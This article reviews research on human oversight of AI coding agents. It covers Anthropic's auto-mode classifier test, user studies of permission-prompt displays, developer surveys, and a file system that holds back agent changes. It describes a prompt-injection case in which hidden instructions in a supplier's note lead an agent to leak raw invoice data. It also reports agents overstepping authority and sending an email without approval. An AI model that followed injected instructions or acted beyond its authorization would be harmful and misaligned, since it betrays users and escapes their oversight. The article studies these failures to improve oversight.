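For the August test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

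The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their false approval rate was therefore 86.4%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points in either direction. In auto mode, an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the user, and it blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that it allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these:

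| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check was most needed. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

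Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also those who clicked fastest, the difference exaggerates the effect of fatigue.

Fatigue within a session explains few of the errors. If testers had caught 17% of the bad commands throughout, their false approval rate would have been 83% instead of 86%. They may have been used to approving commands quickly in their own work, or may have cared little about what happened in a test environment.

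### The test behind a new default

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, a change that took effect on August 14. The company had an interest in the outcome, although an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions.

The test could have made people look worse than they are, because none of their own files were at risk. It could also have made them look better, because they knew about the evaluation and because harmful commands in real work may be less obvious than the ones Anthropic chose.

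Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include a false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier, and a reviewer who rejected every prompt would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Earlier results suggest that the classifier rejects few harmless actions. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. It had also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could have been from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% in the August test.

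The March post also acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August test provides little evidence about such people, since most of its testers evidently did not check carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The percentages also depend on why sessions were flagged. For example, if the safety systems flag sessions in which the classifier blocked something, auto mode would have more flagged sessions without harm,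 which would lower its percentage.

### More objections to plans

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because plans appear less often than permission requests and describe the work in ordinary language.

But users may reject a plan that is neither bad nor dangerous. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers described revising plans with an agent over several rounds, so a rejection may only mean that the user wants a different design. Without knowing which plans were bad, we can't tell whether users judged plans more accurately than commands.

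A plan is also a preview of what the agent will do. Some developers assumed that the agent would follow the plan and reviewed little else. One read the plan but said, "I don't care what it does in between". A developer who works this way would miss a harmful command that the plan didn't mention.

### The same facts in a different order

A request can look harmless even to someone who knows exactly what it will do next. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An attacker's instructions, hidden in a supplier's note, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending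 it would break the user's rule.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They split 80 unpaid volunteers evenly among the four displays, and each person made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's instructions.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the detailed prompt added its exact settings, such as the file and recipient. The log also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and would now send it to the auditor, but it did not indicate whether this was allowed.

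| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in order of time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

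Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The false approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, while approvals of legitimate requests were only about four points lower. People were therefore better at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just refusing more often.

Reorganizing the facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log (plausible range: a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8). The effect on legitimate requests was also uncertain, with an estimated drop of 1.7 points (a drop of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5). The evidence that people decided faster was somewhat stronger, though they may have saved anywhere from a fraction of a second to 11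 seconds.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with the consequence display, as measured by the Brier score, which was 0.143 with the display and 0.164 with the log. The Brier score is the average squared difference between how sure people were, from 0 to 1, and whether they were right, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

However, a Brier score also improves when people are right more often. Someone who always reports a confidence equal to their accuracy, p, gets an average score of p(1 − p). Overall accuracy was 77.5% with the log and 80.8% with the consequence display, which would give scores of 0.174 and 0.155. That difference is almost as large as the one in the study, so the new display probably did little to help people recognize which of their decisions were doubtful.

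The consequence display did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. Some people also missed violations visible in the request itself, such as a prohibited recipient. They approved 7 of 40 of these requests with the consequence display and 10 of 40 with the log.

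The statements people saw were always correct, which a real system could not guarantee. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the display detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate requests. It missed more violations when its records were incomplete. After a miss, a person relying on the summary might approve a request they would have questioned if they had read the full log.

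Harmful requests would also be much rarer in practice. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and people kept the error rates they had with the consequence display, they would stop 76 harmful requests but also refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. Most users wouldn't put up with refusing so much of their agent's work and would probably start approving more requests, both harmful and legitimate.

### Evidence for each explanation

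Hossain and colleagues' results are the best evidence that prompts leave out what people need to know. Participants made only 12 decisions and spent a median of 16 seconds on each conventional prompt, so they were probably not clicking automatically. They still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and did much better when they had more facts.

Anthropic's test is better evidence that people do not read carefully. The command was supposed to be clearly dangerous from its text alone, so a professional tester who read it should have had enough information to refuse. The lower catch rate in long sessions also fits, because the commands did not become harder to understand as sessions went on. But Anthropic did not measure whether testers read the prompts, and some may have read a command without recognizing the danger.

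Developers' own accounts also suggest that close reading is uncommon. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's finished code, the figure was still 61%. These developers may therefore miss harmful actions, such as deleting a file or revealing a password, that may leave no trace in the code.

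Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported habits, not errors, and most of the actions may have been safe.

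In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. But careful developers may also be more likely to inspect changes.

Zhong and colleagues found both problems in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information. These numbers don't show which problem is more common in everyday use, because people usually publish a report only when something has gone wrong or they have found a flaw. Zhong and colleagues argue that uninformative prompts also make users less attentive, since users have little reason to keep reading text that doesn't help them decide.

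Turning off approval prompts may not reflect what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals can be a sign of fatigue, so an agent should not treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

Writing rules in advance does not remove the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written by the users blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's authority than case-by-case approval or a model's decisions did. People had explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions.

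Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study also set rules, such as lists of things an agent must never delete. Most developers in the study never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents short tasks, so they had less reason to watch than someone who leaves an agent running for hours.

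### An email sent without a preview

People want to check some actions much more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can manage files and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a draft.

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their wish for the agent to ask first at an average of 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Yet they rated the agent's success at the email task 3.70, and one said it "did a good job". Another student had told the agent to send the email but expected it to stop for a final check first.

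The importance of a task did not explain the difference. Checking which file to submit for a graded assignment had the highest stakes but the lowest score for wanting the agent to ask first. The agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting, whereas the email had already reached someone else and could not be taken back.

These ratings show that students wanted a preview, but they don't measure how well students would have used one. The students also all did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account. Still, a draft is a much better preview than a command because it shows the recipient, subject and text, which are most of what matters in an email. It is less useful for checking attachments. In the invoice example, a draft would have shown an approved auditor and a file with an ordinary name.

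### Letting a command run before approving its changes

A system can show users how a command actually changes their files before the changes become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that lets an agent run commands but holds back the changes. The user then sees which files the agent has added, altered, renamed or deleted, and chooses whether to keep the changes. Users may still miss things, as they might when reviewing any finished work, but they no longer have to guess what a command will do.

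In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit its task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to accept or reject. The harm was therefore visible in time for the user to reject it, but the test did not measure how often a person would notice it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less.

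Holding back an agent's changes does not protect a secret the agent has already read. YoloFS therefore asks the user for permission before an agent opens a sensitive file, and the request names the file instead of the command. With the altered component, the user would see a request to read a private login key, which is not obviously needed to build a program.
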